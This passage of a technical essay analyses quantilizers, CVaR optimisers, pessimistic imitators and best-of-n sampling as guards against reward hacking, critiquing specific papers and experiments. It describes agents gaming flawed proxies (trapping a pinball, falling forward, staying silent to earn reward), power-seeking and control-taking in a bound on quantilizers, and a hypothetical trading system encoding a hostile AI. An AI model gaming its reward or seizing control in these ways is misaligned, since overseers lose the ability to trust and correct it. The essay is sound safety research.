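| What must be trusted | The base distribution γ and the base cost k | That the posterior gives the true reward function enough probability | That the errors are normal and unbiased, with known variances, and that the step is small |
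| What can go wrong unnoticed | A cost so rare that the estimate of k misses it | A cost that no candidate includes | An error that all the reward models share |

None of these columns requires less trust than the others in every situation. *Embedded Agency* asks where a trusted distribution comes from, how to estimate its expected error and how to choose an acceptable level of risk. It warns that adjusting a quantilizer for higher performance may seem to work until the agent fails, possibly suddenly. In the running example, cutting q from 0.05 to 0.01 nearly doubles the expected proxy utility but makes the guaranteed value negative. A CVaR optimiser can fail just as abruptly, as it did when it switched from D to E at a worst fraction of about 21%.

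A designer can sometimes convert a limit on the size of a cost into a limit on the chance of a failure. The 0.2-quantilizer's expected proxy utility is 2.876 higher than the imitator's, and its expected hidden cost is higher by at most 5k − k = 4k. If the proxy never understates an action's value, the quantilizer therefore does better than the imitator whenever k is below 0.719. The chance that it does no better is at most the designer's probability that k is 0.719 or more.

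The conversion doesn't work in the other direction for Theorem 2.4, which puts no limit on the size of a loss.

### Two cases with the same action

Trusting γ and trusting a posterior differ most clearly when E's cost is real. In both cases below, the designer can choose an action by the posterior mean, by the posterior's CVaR at 5%, or with a 0.2-quantilizer, which ranks actions by the proxy utility U and needs no posterior.

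In the first case, the posterior gives a 10% chance that E has its hidden cost of 200, the same chance the ten candidates gave earlier. E's mean value is 80, so an agent that maximises the mean takes E. Its CVaR at 5% is −100, so the CVaR optimiser takes D. The 0.2-quantilizer takes E with probability 0.005, D with 0.245 and C with 0.75.

In the second case, the cost is just as real, but no candidate in the posterior includes it, so the CVaR optimiser chooses E. Nothing changes for the quantilizer.

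| | Case 1, if the cost is real | Case 1, if it isn't | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximising the posterior mean | −100 | 100 | −100 |
| Maximising CVaR at 5% | 6 | 6 | −100 |
| 0.2-quantilizer | 3.97 | 4.97 | 3.97 |
| Imitator | 1.894 | 2.094 | 1.894 |

With a good posterior, the CVaR optimiser does better than the quantilizer whether or not the cost is real. It can take D every time, while the cap limits the quantilizer to taking D at most 24.5% of the time. The cap exists because D might have been the costly class, but the posterior gives evidence that it isn't. The quantilizer ignores that evidence, so it does about 2 worse if the cost is real and about 1 worse if it isn't.

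When the posterior is wrong about E, the quantilizer is ahead by almost 104. If both cases were possible and the cost were real in each, the CVaR optimiser would have the higher expected value only if the chance of the posterior being wrong about E were below about 2%. That threshold depends on the size of the missed cost. If E's hidden cost were 2,000 with γ unchanged, k would be 2 and the 0.2-quantilizer would have a true value of −5.03 in both cases, so it would give much less protection than the designer intended.

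### Quantilizing a pessimistic score

A designer with both a trusted distribution and a posterior can use both. The agent can score each action pessimistically, by its CVaR over the posterior, and then quantilize on that score. The proof of the cost bound doesn't depend on how the actions are ranked, so the expected hidden cost is still at most k/q, however bad the posterior is.

In the first case, E's score drops to −100 and it goes to the bottom of the ranking. The top fifth of γ now consists of D, C and a sliver of B, and the expected true value is

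0.245 × 6 + 0.75 × 4 + 0.005 × 2 = 4.48,

whether or not E's cost is real. In the second case the pessimistic score equals the proxy utility, so the result is 3.97, the same as for the ordinary quantilizer. The combination does worse than the CVaR optimiser when the posterior is good but avoids its loss of 100 when the posterior misses the cost.

In the first case, the pessimistic quantilizer does better than the ordinary one by 0.51 if the cost is real and worse by 0.49 if it isn't. With only a 10% chance that the cost is real, the ordinary quantilizer has the higher average under the posterior, 4.87 against 4.48, because the cap has already reduced E to one draw in 200. The pessimistic score is worth using if the designer doubts the posterior's 10% or thinks the crash could be much worse. If the crash caused a loss of 2,000, for example, the pessimistic quantilizer would have the higher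 average once the chance that the cost is real exceeded about 5%.

The choice of pessimistic score affects how useful the agent is but not the cost bound. A penalty for spread can rank an action below one that is never better, as the action that scored 6 or 206 showed, and Rockafellar notes the same fault in rules based on mean and variance. CVaR never does this, because if one action is worth at least as much as another under every candidate, its average is at least as high under every reweighting of the candidates, and so its CVaR is too.

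Scoring actions one at a time misses the benefit of hedging, as in the earlier coin toss between X and Y. A designer can keep that benefit by choosing, from all the policies under the cap, the one whose overall value has the highest CVaR. For a single decision, this adds one linear constraint per action to Brown and colleagues' linear programme, so a computer can still solve it efficiently. In the first case, this method gives the same answer as ranking actions by their separate scores.

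Under the worst-case assumption used earlier, pessimism lowers the guaranteed value. A designer who knows only that k is 0.2 must allow for an expected cost of 1 at q = 0.2, even with E gone, because the cost might be on C or D. The guaranteed value is then 4.48 − 1 = 3.48, compared with 3.97 for the ordinary quantilizer. The optimality result implies this, since no other ranking can beat the proxy utility when the designer knows nothing about where the cost lies.

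Pessimism improves the guarantee only if the designer has reason to think it removes some of the hidden cost. A score that never exceeds U can't overstate an action's value by more than U does, so the base cost measured against that score is at most k. In the first case, if E's cost is real, the base cost falls from 0.2 to zero. If the designer could show that the base cost was at most 0.02, they could apply the stopping rule to the pessimistic scores. The rule would stop after D, at q = 0.049, with a guaranteed value of 5.59, close to the CVaR optimiser's 6.

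The designer needs evidence from outside the posterior to support that lower figure. If the designer assumes a remaining cost of 0.02 because the candidates seem to cover every danger, but the second case is true, then E keeps its score of 100, the stopping rule ends at q = 0.001, and the agent takes E every time.

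## Checking the quantilizer's assumptions

The proof of the k/q bound assumes one draw from the trusted distribution itself, and it counts hidden costs without subtracting hidden benefits. In practice, a designer may know only the net effect of what the proxy utility leaves out. Most agents also make many decisions, and the base distribution is often a model trained on people's behaviour. Each of these differences can weaken the bound, and some remove it.

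### Hidden benefits

Carey analyses what he calls a robust reward problem, in which an action's true value is its proxy utility plus a hidden reward that can be positive or negative. The designer knows only that the hidden reward averages at least −k over the trusted distribution. Because this bound applies to the average, a positive hidden reward on one action can offset a negative one on another.

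Suppose that no action's hidden reward is above b. Carey proves that a q-quantilizer's expected true value is then at least

expected proxy utility − k/q − (1 − q)b/q.

The proof subtracts b from every hidden reward so that none is positive, applies the probability cap, and adds b back. When b = 0, the result is Taylor's original guarantee. Carey also shows that no policy has a better guarantee than the best quantilizer, counting the imitator as a quantilizer with q = 1.

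In the running example, allowing a hidden benefit of up to 1 per action lowers the 0.2-quantilizer's guaranteed value from 3.97 to −0.03 (4.97 − 1 − 4). The imitator's guaranteed value stays at 1.894, because the designer knows the average hidden reward under γ directly.

This worst case can occur without a disaster. Classes C, D and E could each be worth 5 less than the proxy utility indicates, and A and B could each be worth 1 more. The average hidden reward under γ would be 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2, which the assumption allows. But the 0.2-quantilizer takes only C, D or E, so it loses the full 5.

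Leaving the benefits out of k, as the original proof requires, fixes this. The base cost here is then 0.2 × 5 = 1, and the cost limit is 5. A designer who has only the net figure can still choose q with the earlier stopping rule by replacing k with k + b. In the example, the best q is 0.2 for b up to 0.394 and 0.5 for b from there to 0.894, and imitation is best for larger b.

Carey's other two cases favour different optimisers. If no action can lose more than L but hidden benefits have no upper limit, the maximiser guarantees the highest proxy utility minus L, and the imitator guarantees the average proxy utility minus k. A quantilizer that leaves out some of the trusted actions guarantees only its expected proxy utility minus L, which is never better than the maximiser's guarantee. Every action it takes could lose L while enormous benefits on the omitted actions keep the average at −k.

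In Theorem 8, Carey claims that, in this case, no policy can guarantee more than either the maximiser's figure or the imitator's. This is too strong, because each can guarantee its own figure and one is usually higher. The proof limits a policy's worst-case result to a weighted average of the two figures, which can exceed the lower figure but not the higher one. The practical advice still holds, so the designer should either maximise or imitate, depending on which has the better guarantee.

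If hidden rewards are unbounded in both directions, only the imitator has a guarantee. Any other policy takes some action more often than γ does and another less often. An adversary can assign a loss to the first action and a benefit to the second so that they average to zero under γ, while making the policy's expected loss arbitrarily large.

The table applies these results to the running example with k = 0.2, treating each class as a single action.

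| Range of each action's hidden reward | 0.2-quantilizer | Maximiser | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 0 | 3.97 | −100 | 1.894 |
| At most 1 | −0.03 | −1,099 | 1.894 |
| At least −50, no upper limit | −45.03 | 50 | 1.894 |
| At least −200, no upper limit | −195.03 | −100 | 1.894 |
| No limit in either direction | none | none | 1.894 |

Which row applies depends on the task. An autonomous agent with an open-ended task can do very large amounts of good or harm, so it belongs in the last row. For a narrow task, the first row is plausible if the designer's proxy and the demonstrations together cover everything important, and if the trusted source's actions don't often have large benefits that the proxy misses. Of the three games in Carey's experiments, one belongs in the first row and two belong in the last.

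### Side effects of ordinary actions

Taylor also worried that most everyday human actions might have very good or very bad effects through long chains of consequences, and that a superintelligent system might be able to predict which. The expected hidden cost under γ would then be large, but balanced by an equally large expected benefit. A quantilizer might keep most of the cost and lose the benefit.

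How much this matters depends on what the quantilizer knows. Suppose each trade in the running example also changes the wider economy by +10 or −10, with equal probability. If the quantilizer has no information about which trades do harm, each trade's expected side effect is zero and adds nothing to k.

If the quantilizer does have such information, it might rank the harmful trades highly, so the designer has to count the harm without the offsetting benefit. That raises k from 0.2 to about 5.2 and the cost limit at q = 0.2 from 1 to about 26. The tighter limit, the average cost of the costliest fifth of γ, is about 11. Both limits are well above the quantilizer's expected proxy utility of 4.97. A better-informed quantilizer can therefore need a larger k, even with the same actions and the same trusted source.

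These are worst cases. If the scores are unrelated to the side effects, the side effects still cancel on average. A designer can look for a relationship by comparing the side effects of high-scoring and low-scoring trusted actions, at least when people can observe those effects.

### Many decisions instead of one

Taylor uses two games to show how repetition weakens the bound. In each game, the agent picks a number between 0 and 1 and gains that much utility. The trusted source picks its numbers uniformly at random.

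An agent that quantilizes each game separately at 12.5% always names two numbers of at least 0.875. The trusted source produces such a pair with probability 1/64. If all the hidden cost lies on those pairs, the agent's expected cost is 64 times the base cost. The agent could instead rank pairs by their total and draw from the top 12.5%, which are those totalling at least 1.5. Its expected cost is then at most 8 times the base cost.

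The extra risk brings little extra utility. The expected total is 1.875 for separate quantilizing and 1.667 for quantilizing the pair.

With n separate decisions, the limit is (1/q)ⁿ times the base cost. For ten decisions at q = 0.2, that is almost ten million times the base cost. To keep the overall limit at 5 times the base cost, the agent would need q = 0.85 for each of ten decisions, or 0.984 for each of a hundred, and would then do little more than imitate.

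Quantilizing whole plans keeps the bound but can make the agent much less useful. Suppose the agent in the running example makes 100 trades. About 9.5% of the trusted source's 100-trade plans include E at least once, and E adds so much to the score that nearly all of those plans rank above the rest. A 0.1-quantilizer over whole plans would therefore have about a 95% chance of choosing a plan that includes E. Its expected true value would be about 100, compared with 189 for imitation. The best choice of q, roughly 0.75, raises this to only about 191.

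### Assuming that costs add up

Taylor repairs this by assuming that the total hidden cost is the sum of a separate cost for each decision. The bound then applies to each decision, so the expected total cost is at most 1/q times the total base cost, however many decisions there are. In the 100-trade example, an agent that quantilizes each trade at q = 0.2 has a guaranteed value of 397, about twice what it could get by quantilizing whole plans.

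The assumption fails when harm depends on a combination of decisions. Suppose that class D trades are harmless individually, but more than 30 of them in a series of 100 would crash the market. The imitator chooses D 4.9% of the time and would make more than 30 such trades less than once in 10¹⁶ series. The 0.2-quantilizer chooses D 24.5% of the time and would make more than 30 in about 8% of series. The crash becomes about 10¹⁵ times as likely, even though no single decision becomes more than five times as likely.

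Taylor's own counterexample is more extreme. A trading system buys or sells one Google share every minute, and the trusted source makes each choice by a fair coin toss. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the resulting file as a program. Suppose the system's trades encode the source code of a hostile AI. Each trade is at most twice as likely as under the coin toss, so the additive assumption implies that the system is at most twice as costly as the trusted source. But the system is certain to produce a file that the coin tosses would produce with a probability of about 2 to the power of minus one million.

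Taylor notes that quantilizing each decision separately would not produce that sequence, since the trades have to be coordinated. The example shows that a limit on each decision does not by itself rule out a coordinated policy. Taylor leaves open whether some intermediate assumption would allow separate quantilizing while forbidding such a sequence.

### Quantilal control

Vanessa Kosoy extended quantilization to finite Markov decision processes, a standard model of sequential decisions. The agent is in one of a finite number of states, each with a reward, and its action affects the chances of moving to each of the other states. Kosoy assumes that the hidden cost is also a fixed penalty for each state, and that the designer knows the average penalty, k, under a trusted policy.

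For any policy, let Z(s) be the share of time that the agent spends in state s, counting earlier time more heavily if the designer discounts the future. Let Z₀(s) be the same share under the trusted policy. Kosoy proves that the policy with the best guarantee, which she calls quantilal, maximises

expected reward − k × (the largest value of Z(s)/Z₀(s) over all states).

This is the guaranteed value from earlier sections, with visits to states in place of actions. Drawing from the top fraction no longer works, because an agent may have to pass through some states to reach others and so can't choose its visits freely. Kosoy shows that linear programming can find the value of the best policy in polynomial time. When the discount is geometric, some quantilal policy depends only on the current state. It may need to choose between actions at random, which an ordinary optimal policy never has to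 do.

Quantilal control handles harmful combinations if the state records them. In the example with D trades, the state can include a running count of those trades. The trusted source almost never reaches a count of 31, so the cap on state visits keeps the agent from reaching it often. In the share-trading example, the state would have to include the contents of the file. There are about 2 to the power of one million possible files, so an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the number of states is useless there. The designer also has to know which combinations matter and how actions change the state. Kosoy left the problem of learning an unknown environment for later work.

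### Harmful actions in the base distribution

The base cost k accounts for the harm that a trusted source sometimes does, but not for errors in a model of that source. A small q amplifies both. If the model overstates the probability of some actions by a factor of up to r, the limit on expected cost rises from k/q to rk/q. For example, if the model gives E a probability of 0.003 instead of 0.001, the 0.2-quantilizer would take E 1.5% of the time and have an expected cost of 3, although the designer calculated a limit of 1. If the model gives any probability to an action that the trusted source never takes, k no longer limits the expected cost.

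A designer can test the quantilizer by examining draws from it before it acts on any of them. At q = 0.2, E appears once in 200 draws on average, so the designer would need about 600 draws for a 95% chance of seeing E at least once, compared with about 3,000 from the base distribution. The draws also come from the model that the quantilizer will use, so they can reveal the model's errors. The test works only if people can recognise a harmful action from its description.

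### A base distribution learned from data

Training a model to imitate people does little to discourage the most dangerous kind of error, which is giving a little probability to actions people never take. A common training objective mainly penalises the model for giving low probability to things people did. If the model puts 0.1% of its probability on actions people never take, its average loss rises by only 0.001 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

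*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a KL limit can keep a new policy very close to a learned base policy that is itself very close to the trusted policy, while the KL divergence from the new policy to the trusted policy is infinite. This happens if the learned and new policies occasionally choose an action that the trusted policy never does.

Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator. It considers every computable model of the trusted source, starts by giving shorter programs more weight, and updates the weights on the data. The theorem applies when something simple to describe happens for the first time. Even then, some policy with nearly the highest possible proxy utility remains close to the imitator. The proof has three steps:

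1. Take any program that models the trusted source. Write a second program that behaves identically until the new event happens, and then searches for a near-optimal policy and follows it.
2. Count the extra length of the second program. It needs the code for the search and for describing the utility function, the event and one number used in the search. Call this extra length Δ bits. The second program's starting weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the first's.
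3. Compare the two programs on the data. The event has never happened before, so both made the same predictions, and the ratio of their weights has not changed.

The imitator therefore assigns the near-optimal policy a probability of at least 2^(−Δ), and the KL divergence between the two is at most Δ bits. This holds even if the people in the data would never behave as that policy does.

The theorem's argument about KL limits also applies to quantilizers. The imitator gives every course of action at least 2^(−Δ) times its probability under the near-optimal policy, so that policy obeys the probability cap for q = 2^(−Δ). A quantilizer with that q, ranking whole courses of action drawn from the imitator, would do at least as well as that policy on the proxy utility. If Δ were 300 bits, a single 0.1-quantilizer would use only 3.3 of them, but an agent that quantilized each decision separately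 at 0.1 could use all 300 in about 90 decisions. The theorem gives only a minimum for the share of probability at risk, so a moderate q does not prove safety either.

More data helps very slowly. As the data grow, the simplest event that has not yet happened becomes more complex, so Δ rises. But Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this problem to that of self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

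No real system is an ideal Bayesian imitator, so they also tried a language model, Mixtral. Their agent played a teacher in a conversation and earned more reward the more positive the student's replies were. Mixtral wrote the student's replies and was also the base policy. The agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for each conversation.

The agents learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half of the maximum reward, and once the conversation was silent, keeping it silent used almost none of the budget. A second language model rated the base policy's conversations better than those of the 20-nat agents 89% of the time, and better than those of the 10-nat agents 85% of the time.

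A policy that always did something people do once in 22,000 conversations would be 10 nats from human behaviour. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a student with silence. If they are right, the agent stayed within its budget relative to Mixtral but not relative to people. The experiment didn't test the theorem's claim that near-optimal policies are simple to describe. It also used looser limits than most quantilizers would have, since a budget of 10 nats corresponds to a q of about 1 in 22,000.

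### A pessimistic imitator

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the imitator's average over models with a minimum. Their pessimistic imitator keeps the models that have substantial weight given the evidence so far, and assigns each action the lowest probability it has under any of them. If the true model of the trusted source is among those kept, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the trusted source does. They cite a theorem that, with high probability, the true model is never dropped, provided it was an initial candidate and the threshold for keeping models is low enough.

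The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks a person for help with a probability equal to the shortfall. A quantilizer can often avoid asking, because the lowest probabilities need to add up to only q to fill its top fraction.

Suppose the designer has two equally credible models of the trusted source in the running example. The first is γ, which is correct. The second moves 0.001 of the probability from A to a new action, F, which has a proxy utility of 1,000 and a hidden cost of 10,000. A 0.2-quantilizer that used the average of the two models would take F once in 400 draws, and its expected true value would be −18.5. If it instead used the lower of the two models' probabilities for each action, F would have a probability of zero. The other probabilities would add up to 0.999, more than the 0.2 that the quantilizer needs, and its expected true value would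 again be 3.97.

Nobody has a practical way to run the ideal version of this imitator. An ensemble of imitation models is an obvious substitute, but, as with ensembles of reward models, it protects only against errors that at least one of the models avoids. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend it where catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the plausible models. The need for human help falls over time but may be considerable at first.

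### The claim that a quantilizer is an optimiser with few bits

One criticism of quantilizers is that they are no safer than a perfect optimiser that can only output a short message. The critic argues that a q-quantilizer performs about as well as an optimiser whose strategy must fit into log₂(1/q) bits, give or take a constant. Limiting an AI's output is an old proposal that many safety researchers consider inadequate, so the critic concludes that quantilizing is inadequate too.

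The optimiser can match the quantilizer by using a fixed pseudo-random list of strategies sampled from the base distribution. Among the first k/q entries, for a small k such as 5, at least one will almost certainly be in the top fraction q. The optimiser can specify that entry by its position in the list, which takes about log₂(1/q) bits.

To match the optimiser, the quantilizer needs a base distribution that gives every short strategy a reasonable probability. The best strategy of n bits then has a base probability of about 2⁻ⁿ or somewhat less, so a quantilizer with q that small would find it or something equally good.

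The second half fails for a base distribution of human actions, because such a distribution can give a short strategy zero probability. In the running example, a 0.2-quantilizer has log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits, which is enough to specify any one of the five classes. An optimiser with the same number of bits would choose E and get −100, while the quantilizer has an expected true value of 3.97.

The comparison changes if the length of a message depends on γ, so that naming an action a takes log₂(1/γ(a)) bits. An optimiser with n bits can then choose only actions with a base probability of at least 2⁻ⁿ, so its expected hidden cost is at most 2ⁿ × k, the same bound as for a quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ. In the example, E now takes almost 10 bits to name. An optimiser with 2.32 bits can name only A or B, so it picks B and gets 2.

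The first half of the argument holds for proxy utility but not for hidden cost. If the list is fixed, the entry the optimiser picks could be the one with the hidden cost. If the list is freshly drawn at random and the optimiser has no other options, it is doing best-of-n and has that method's cost bound. An optimiser that can also output short strategies from outside the list has no such bound.

The criticism is strongest for a base distribution that favours simple programs, such as the ideal Bayesian imitator in new situations. Cohen and colleagues prove that this imitator assigns probability to short strategies that no person would follow.

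### Quantilizers and power-seeking

A second criticism is that quantilizers may seek power as maximisers do. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli compare a small set of outcomes with a larger set that contains n copies of it. They take a utility function and consider every way of reassigning its values among the outcomes. For a quantilizer with a uniform base distribution, the reassignments that make it favour the larger set outnumber those that make it favour the smaller set by at least n to 1. They prove similar results for maximisers, satisficers, best-of-k and agents that minimise utility.

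Their simplest example is the video game Pac-Man. If the player goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can reach an apple or a cherry. Suppose the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. A quantilizer with q = 1/3 takes the best outcome, as a maximiser would, so it goes right in four of the six possible orders and left in two. With q = 2/3, it is more likely to go right in two orders and equally likely to go either way in the other four. The agent seeks power in the sense that it tends to stay alive, which keeps more options open.

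The proof requires a uniform base distribution over outcomes, a distribution no one has reason to trust. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that the result also holds for other base distributions, provided every outcome in the larger set is at least as likely as every outcome in the smaller one.

The conjecture's condition will often fail for a trusted distribution. Suppose the larger set consists of outcomes in which the agent takes control away from people, and the trusted distribution gives these outcomes a total probability of p. The quantilizer then takes control with probability at most p/q, whatever its utility function. If p is less than q/2, it is more likely than not to leave people in control. With p = 0.001 and q = 0.2, the probability of taking control is at most 0.5%.

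The same cap is less reassuring for milder forms of power-seeking. People routinely save money, gather resources and keep their options open, so p is large for these outcomes and p/q may exceed 1. The designer also has to estimate p from the distribution the quantilizer actually draws from. If that distribution is a learned model, it may take control more often than the people it imitates.

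## What experiments have shown

In experiments with a flawed proxy utility, cautious optimisers have usually matched or beaten a maximiser. Results against plain imitation are more mixed. None of the experiments below estimates the base cost k and then checks whether the hidden cost stays under k/q, so they don't test the bound itself.

### Quantilizers in three control tasks

Carey took three standard simulated tasks and replaced the usual reward with a proxy that an agent could game.

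| Task | Proxy reward | True reward | Demonstrations | What the maximiser did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | How far right the car is | −1 for every time step | 901 | Stayed on the right-hand hill and ignored the finish line |
| Hopper | Average forward lean at the ankle | Time before falling plus distance travelled | 3,835 | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | Game score | Game score minus a penalty for time the ball spends trapped between two bumpers | 380 | Trapped the ball there, where it bounces indefinitely |

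People played each game to provide demonstrations. To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked whole games by their proxy reward, kept the top fraction q, and trained a network to predict the player's next move in those games. The imitator was the same network trained on all the games, and the maximiser was a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Carey reported results for q = 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, with five training runs each.

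All three maximisers scored well on the proxy and badly on the true reward, and the quantilizers beat them in every task. The quantilizers clearly beat the imitator only in Hopper at q = 0.01. Larger values of q hardly improved on imitation in Hopper, and the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator in the other two tasks. The abstract's claim that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is therefore true of the maximisers but not of the imitator.

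Hopper suited quantilization because people who leaned further forward also tended to travel further, so the games with the highest proxy reward were better games. Hopper also had the most data. At q = 0.01, the quantilizer learned from about 38 games in Hopper, 9 in Mountain Car and 4 in Video Pinball. Four games are very few for training a network on screen images. In Video Pinball, even the proxy reward showed no clear trend as q fell, which suggests that the networks approximated the quantilizers poorly.

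Video Pinball was the only task where the theoretical guarantee for quantilizers applied, because its hidden reward is never positive. A quantilizer can satisfy the guarantee without beating the imitator, so the result doesn't contradict it. The game also allows a simple test of the bound. Hidden cost is proportional to the share of time the ball spends between the bumpers, so a true quantilizer's average share should be at most 1/q times the demonstrators'. At q = 0.01 that limit is 100 times, which rules out nothing if the demonstrators' share is more than 1%. Carey shows the hidden losses only in a chart and doesn't make this comparison.

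The successful Hopper agent didn't satisfy the probability cap. The players could push each joint only with a force of −1, 0 or 1, but the agent applied the average of the network's predictions. If the network gave a 70% chance to 1 and a 30% chance to −1, the agent applied 0.4, a force no player could apply. Such an action has zero probability under the base distribution, so k places no limit on its cost. The Hopper result is evidence that imitating high-scoring demonstrations can work well, but the cap can't explain the agent's success.

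### Variance-aware policies

Banerjee and colleagues first tried their method in a simulation with three actions, starting from a policy that chose each action equally often. They drew 1,000 sets of noisy reward estimates and optimised a policy against each. The vanilla policy did worse than the starting policy 39% of the time, and the variance-aware policy did so 0.15% of the time. (The second figure can't be a simple count, since 0.15% of 1,000 is one and a half.)

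A gap that wide requires very uneven noise. In the earlier example with true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, variances of 9, 1 and 1 gave risks of 26% and 20%. Risks of 39% and 0.15% in that example would require the worst option's variance to be about 900 times that of the other two. Another of their simulations shows the same dependence. With noise variances between 3 and 100, the variance of the vanilla policy's results was 16 times that of the variance-aware policy's. With noise variances between 3 and 10, the ratio was only 1.5.

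The language model tests used seven pairings of a model with a reward source. For each pairing, the researchers trained 80 vanilla and 80 variance-aware policies, 1,120 in all. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on the average score of ten reward models and measured its true reward with a separate, larger reward model.

In the experiments with Qwen2.5-0.5B and Mistral-7B, a commercial language model was asked to speak for a diverse population and give a range, between 1 and 100, for the aesthetic value of each answer. The training reward was a random number from that range, and the midpoint served as the true reward.

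The table gives each method's risk, meaning the share of policies that did no better than the reference policy. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two methods were equally risky. The last column gives the p-value recalculated with the test that Banerjee and colleagues name, a one-sided comparison of two proportions with 80 policies for each method.

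| Language model | Source of rewards | Vanilla risk | Variance-aware risk | Published p-value | Recalculated p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Ten reward models | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.00003 | 0.00003 |
| Mistral-7B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.028 | 0.19 |
| Mistral-7B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.000003 | 0.000004 |
| Mistral-7B | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.014 | 0.010 |
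| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.038 | 0.24 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.0007 | 0.0006 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.042 | 0.24 |

The variance-aware policies had lower risk in all seven pairings. Banerjee and colleagues call all seven differences statistically significant, but only four remain significant after the recalculation. Chance could easily account for the differences of 0.05 and 0.07.

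### Why the risk fell

Average true reward did not differ significantly between the two methods in any pairing, but the variance-aware policies' scores varied less. For GPT-2, the vanilla policies averaged 0.31 with a variance of 0.076, and the variance-aware policies averaged 0.34 with a variance of 0.012. If the scores follow a normal distribution, each method's risk of scoring below the reference policy implies that the reference scored about 0.16. Both methods therefore improved on the reference on average, and the variance-aware policies fell below it less often because their scores varied less.

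Lower variance reduces the risk of scoring below the reference only if the average policy scores above it. If a flaw in the reward model pushed both averages to 0.1 below the reference without changing the variances, the risk would be 64% for the vanilla policies and 82% for the variance-aware ones.

The tests with prompted rewards could not show how the method handles a proxy that is systematically wrong. A random number from a range equals the midpoint on average, so defining the midpoint as the true reward made the noise unbiased. No answer had a hidden harm that the range failed to reflect. These six pairings show only that the method copes better with random noise, the kind the theory assumes.

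The average gain over the reference policy in these pairings was also tiny, between 0.02 and 0.22 points on the 100-point scale by the same normal approximation. The learning rate listed for Qwen is about 3 × 10⁻⁹, thousands of times smaller than for the other two models. Unless that is a misprint, training can hardly have changed Qwen.

The GPT-2 experiment provides the better evidence because its true reward came from a model that was not used in training. Risk fell from 0.29 to 0.05, which is a large drop. The researchers adjusted the penalties to move both kinds of policy about equally far from the reference, so the variance-aware policies were not safer merely because they had changed less. However, the true reward still came from a reward model, so the test would miss any flaw that model shared with the ten used in training.

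These results do not directly confirm Theorem 2.4, because the theorem limits squared distance and Banerjee and colleagues trained the language models with the logarithmic version of their method.

One result does agree with the theory's general prediction that the method helps most when some estimates are much noisier than others. The researchers retrained Qwen with narrower scoring scales, which made the noise more even across answers. The ratio of the vanilla variance to the variance-aware variance was 4.5 on a scale of 1 to 100, and it fell to 3.7, 2.6 and 1.8 on scales ending at 50, 20 and 10.

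### Best-of-n and pessimistic sampling

Experiments with best-of-n show most clearly how a proxy fails under stronger optimisation, because a developer can raise n and measure how the true reward changes. Huang and colleagues did this with mathematics and science questions, where the true reward is whether the answer is correct. They compared best-of-n with their own pessimistic sampling method, which has a separate setting for caution.

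Their method resembles a quantilizer in that it discards answers scoring below a threshold and samples from the rest of the base distribution, but it also weights each remaining answer in proportion to how far its score exceeds the threshold. The ratio of an answer's probability under this method to its probability under the base distribution has a maximum, so the expected hidden cost is at most that maximum times k.

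The next table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to the unmodified model, Phi-3-Mini. The first number in each cell is for pessimistic sampling and the second for best-of-n with n = 8,192. The reward models increase in size from left to right, from 1.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

| Questions | OASST | Gemma | Llama | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.9 / −5.6 | 5.6 / 4.1 | 12.0 / 12.1 | 12.4 / 13.1 |
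| MMLU (mathematics and chemistry) | −0.7 / −5.6 | 14.3 / 7.6 | 24.5 / 25.4 | 21.1 / 16.2 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 3.4 / 3.3 | 18.4 / 15.4 | 41.5 / 41.7 | 26.7 / 21.7 |

Pessimistic sampling did better in 8 of the 12 cases, but the error ranges overlap in all except GSM8K with OASST. In that case, best-of-n was less accurate than a single answer, while pessimistic sampling was about as accurate as one. With the Llama reward model, even 8,192 samples did not visibly reduce accuracy. How much caution helps depends heavily on the quality of the proxy.

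The comparison also favours the pessimistic method, because the researchers report it at its best caution setting but fix n at a very high value for best-of-n. Best-of-n would be more competitive with a well-chosen n. Huang and colleagues expect it to do well on these tasks because, in their theory, tuned best-of-n is close to optimal when every answer is either right or wrong.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, propose HedgeTune, an algorithm for choosing n. It uses a set of answers whose proxy and true rewards are both known to find where the true reward peaks. Their main theorem is that as optimisation gets stronger, the expected true reward either keeps moving in one direction or changes direction exactly once.

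As stated, the theorem covers any bounded, non-negative true reward, which is too broad. Suppose an answer is worth 1 if its score lies between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and is worth 0 otherwise. The expected true reward of best-of-n is then

0.9ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ + 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

This rises to 0.61 at n = 3, falls to about 0.05 near n = 45, and climbs back to 0.63 at n = 1,000. Best-of-n is certain to produce a single peak if the true reward itself rises and then falls as the score increases. The running example meets that condition and peaks at n = 10.

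Finding the peak requires data that include examples of the harm. If a sample from the running example missed class E, the true reward would appear to rise with every increase in n, and tuning would select the largest n available.

### Penalising unfamiliar answers

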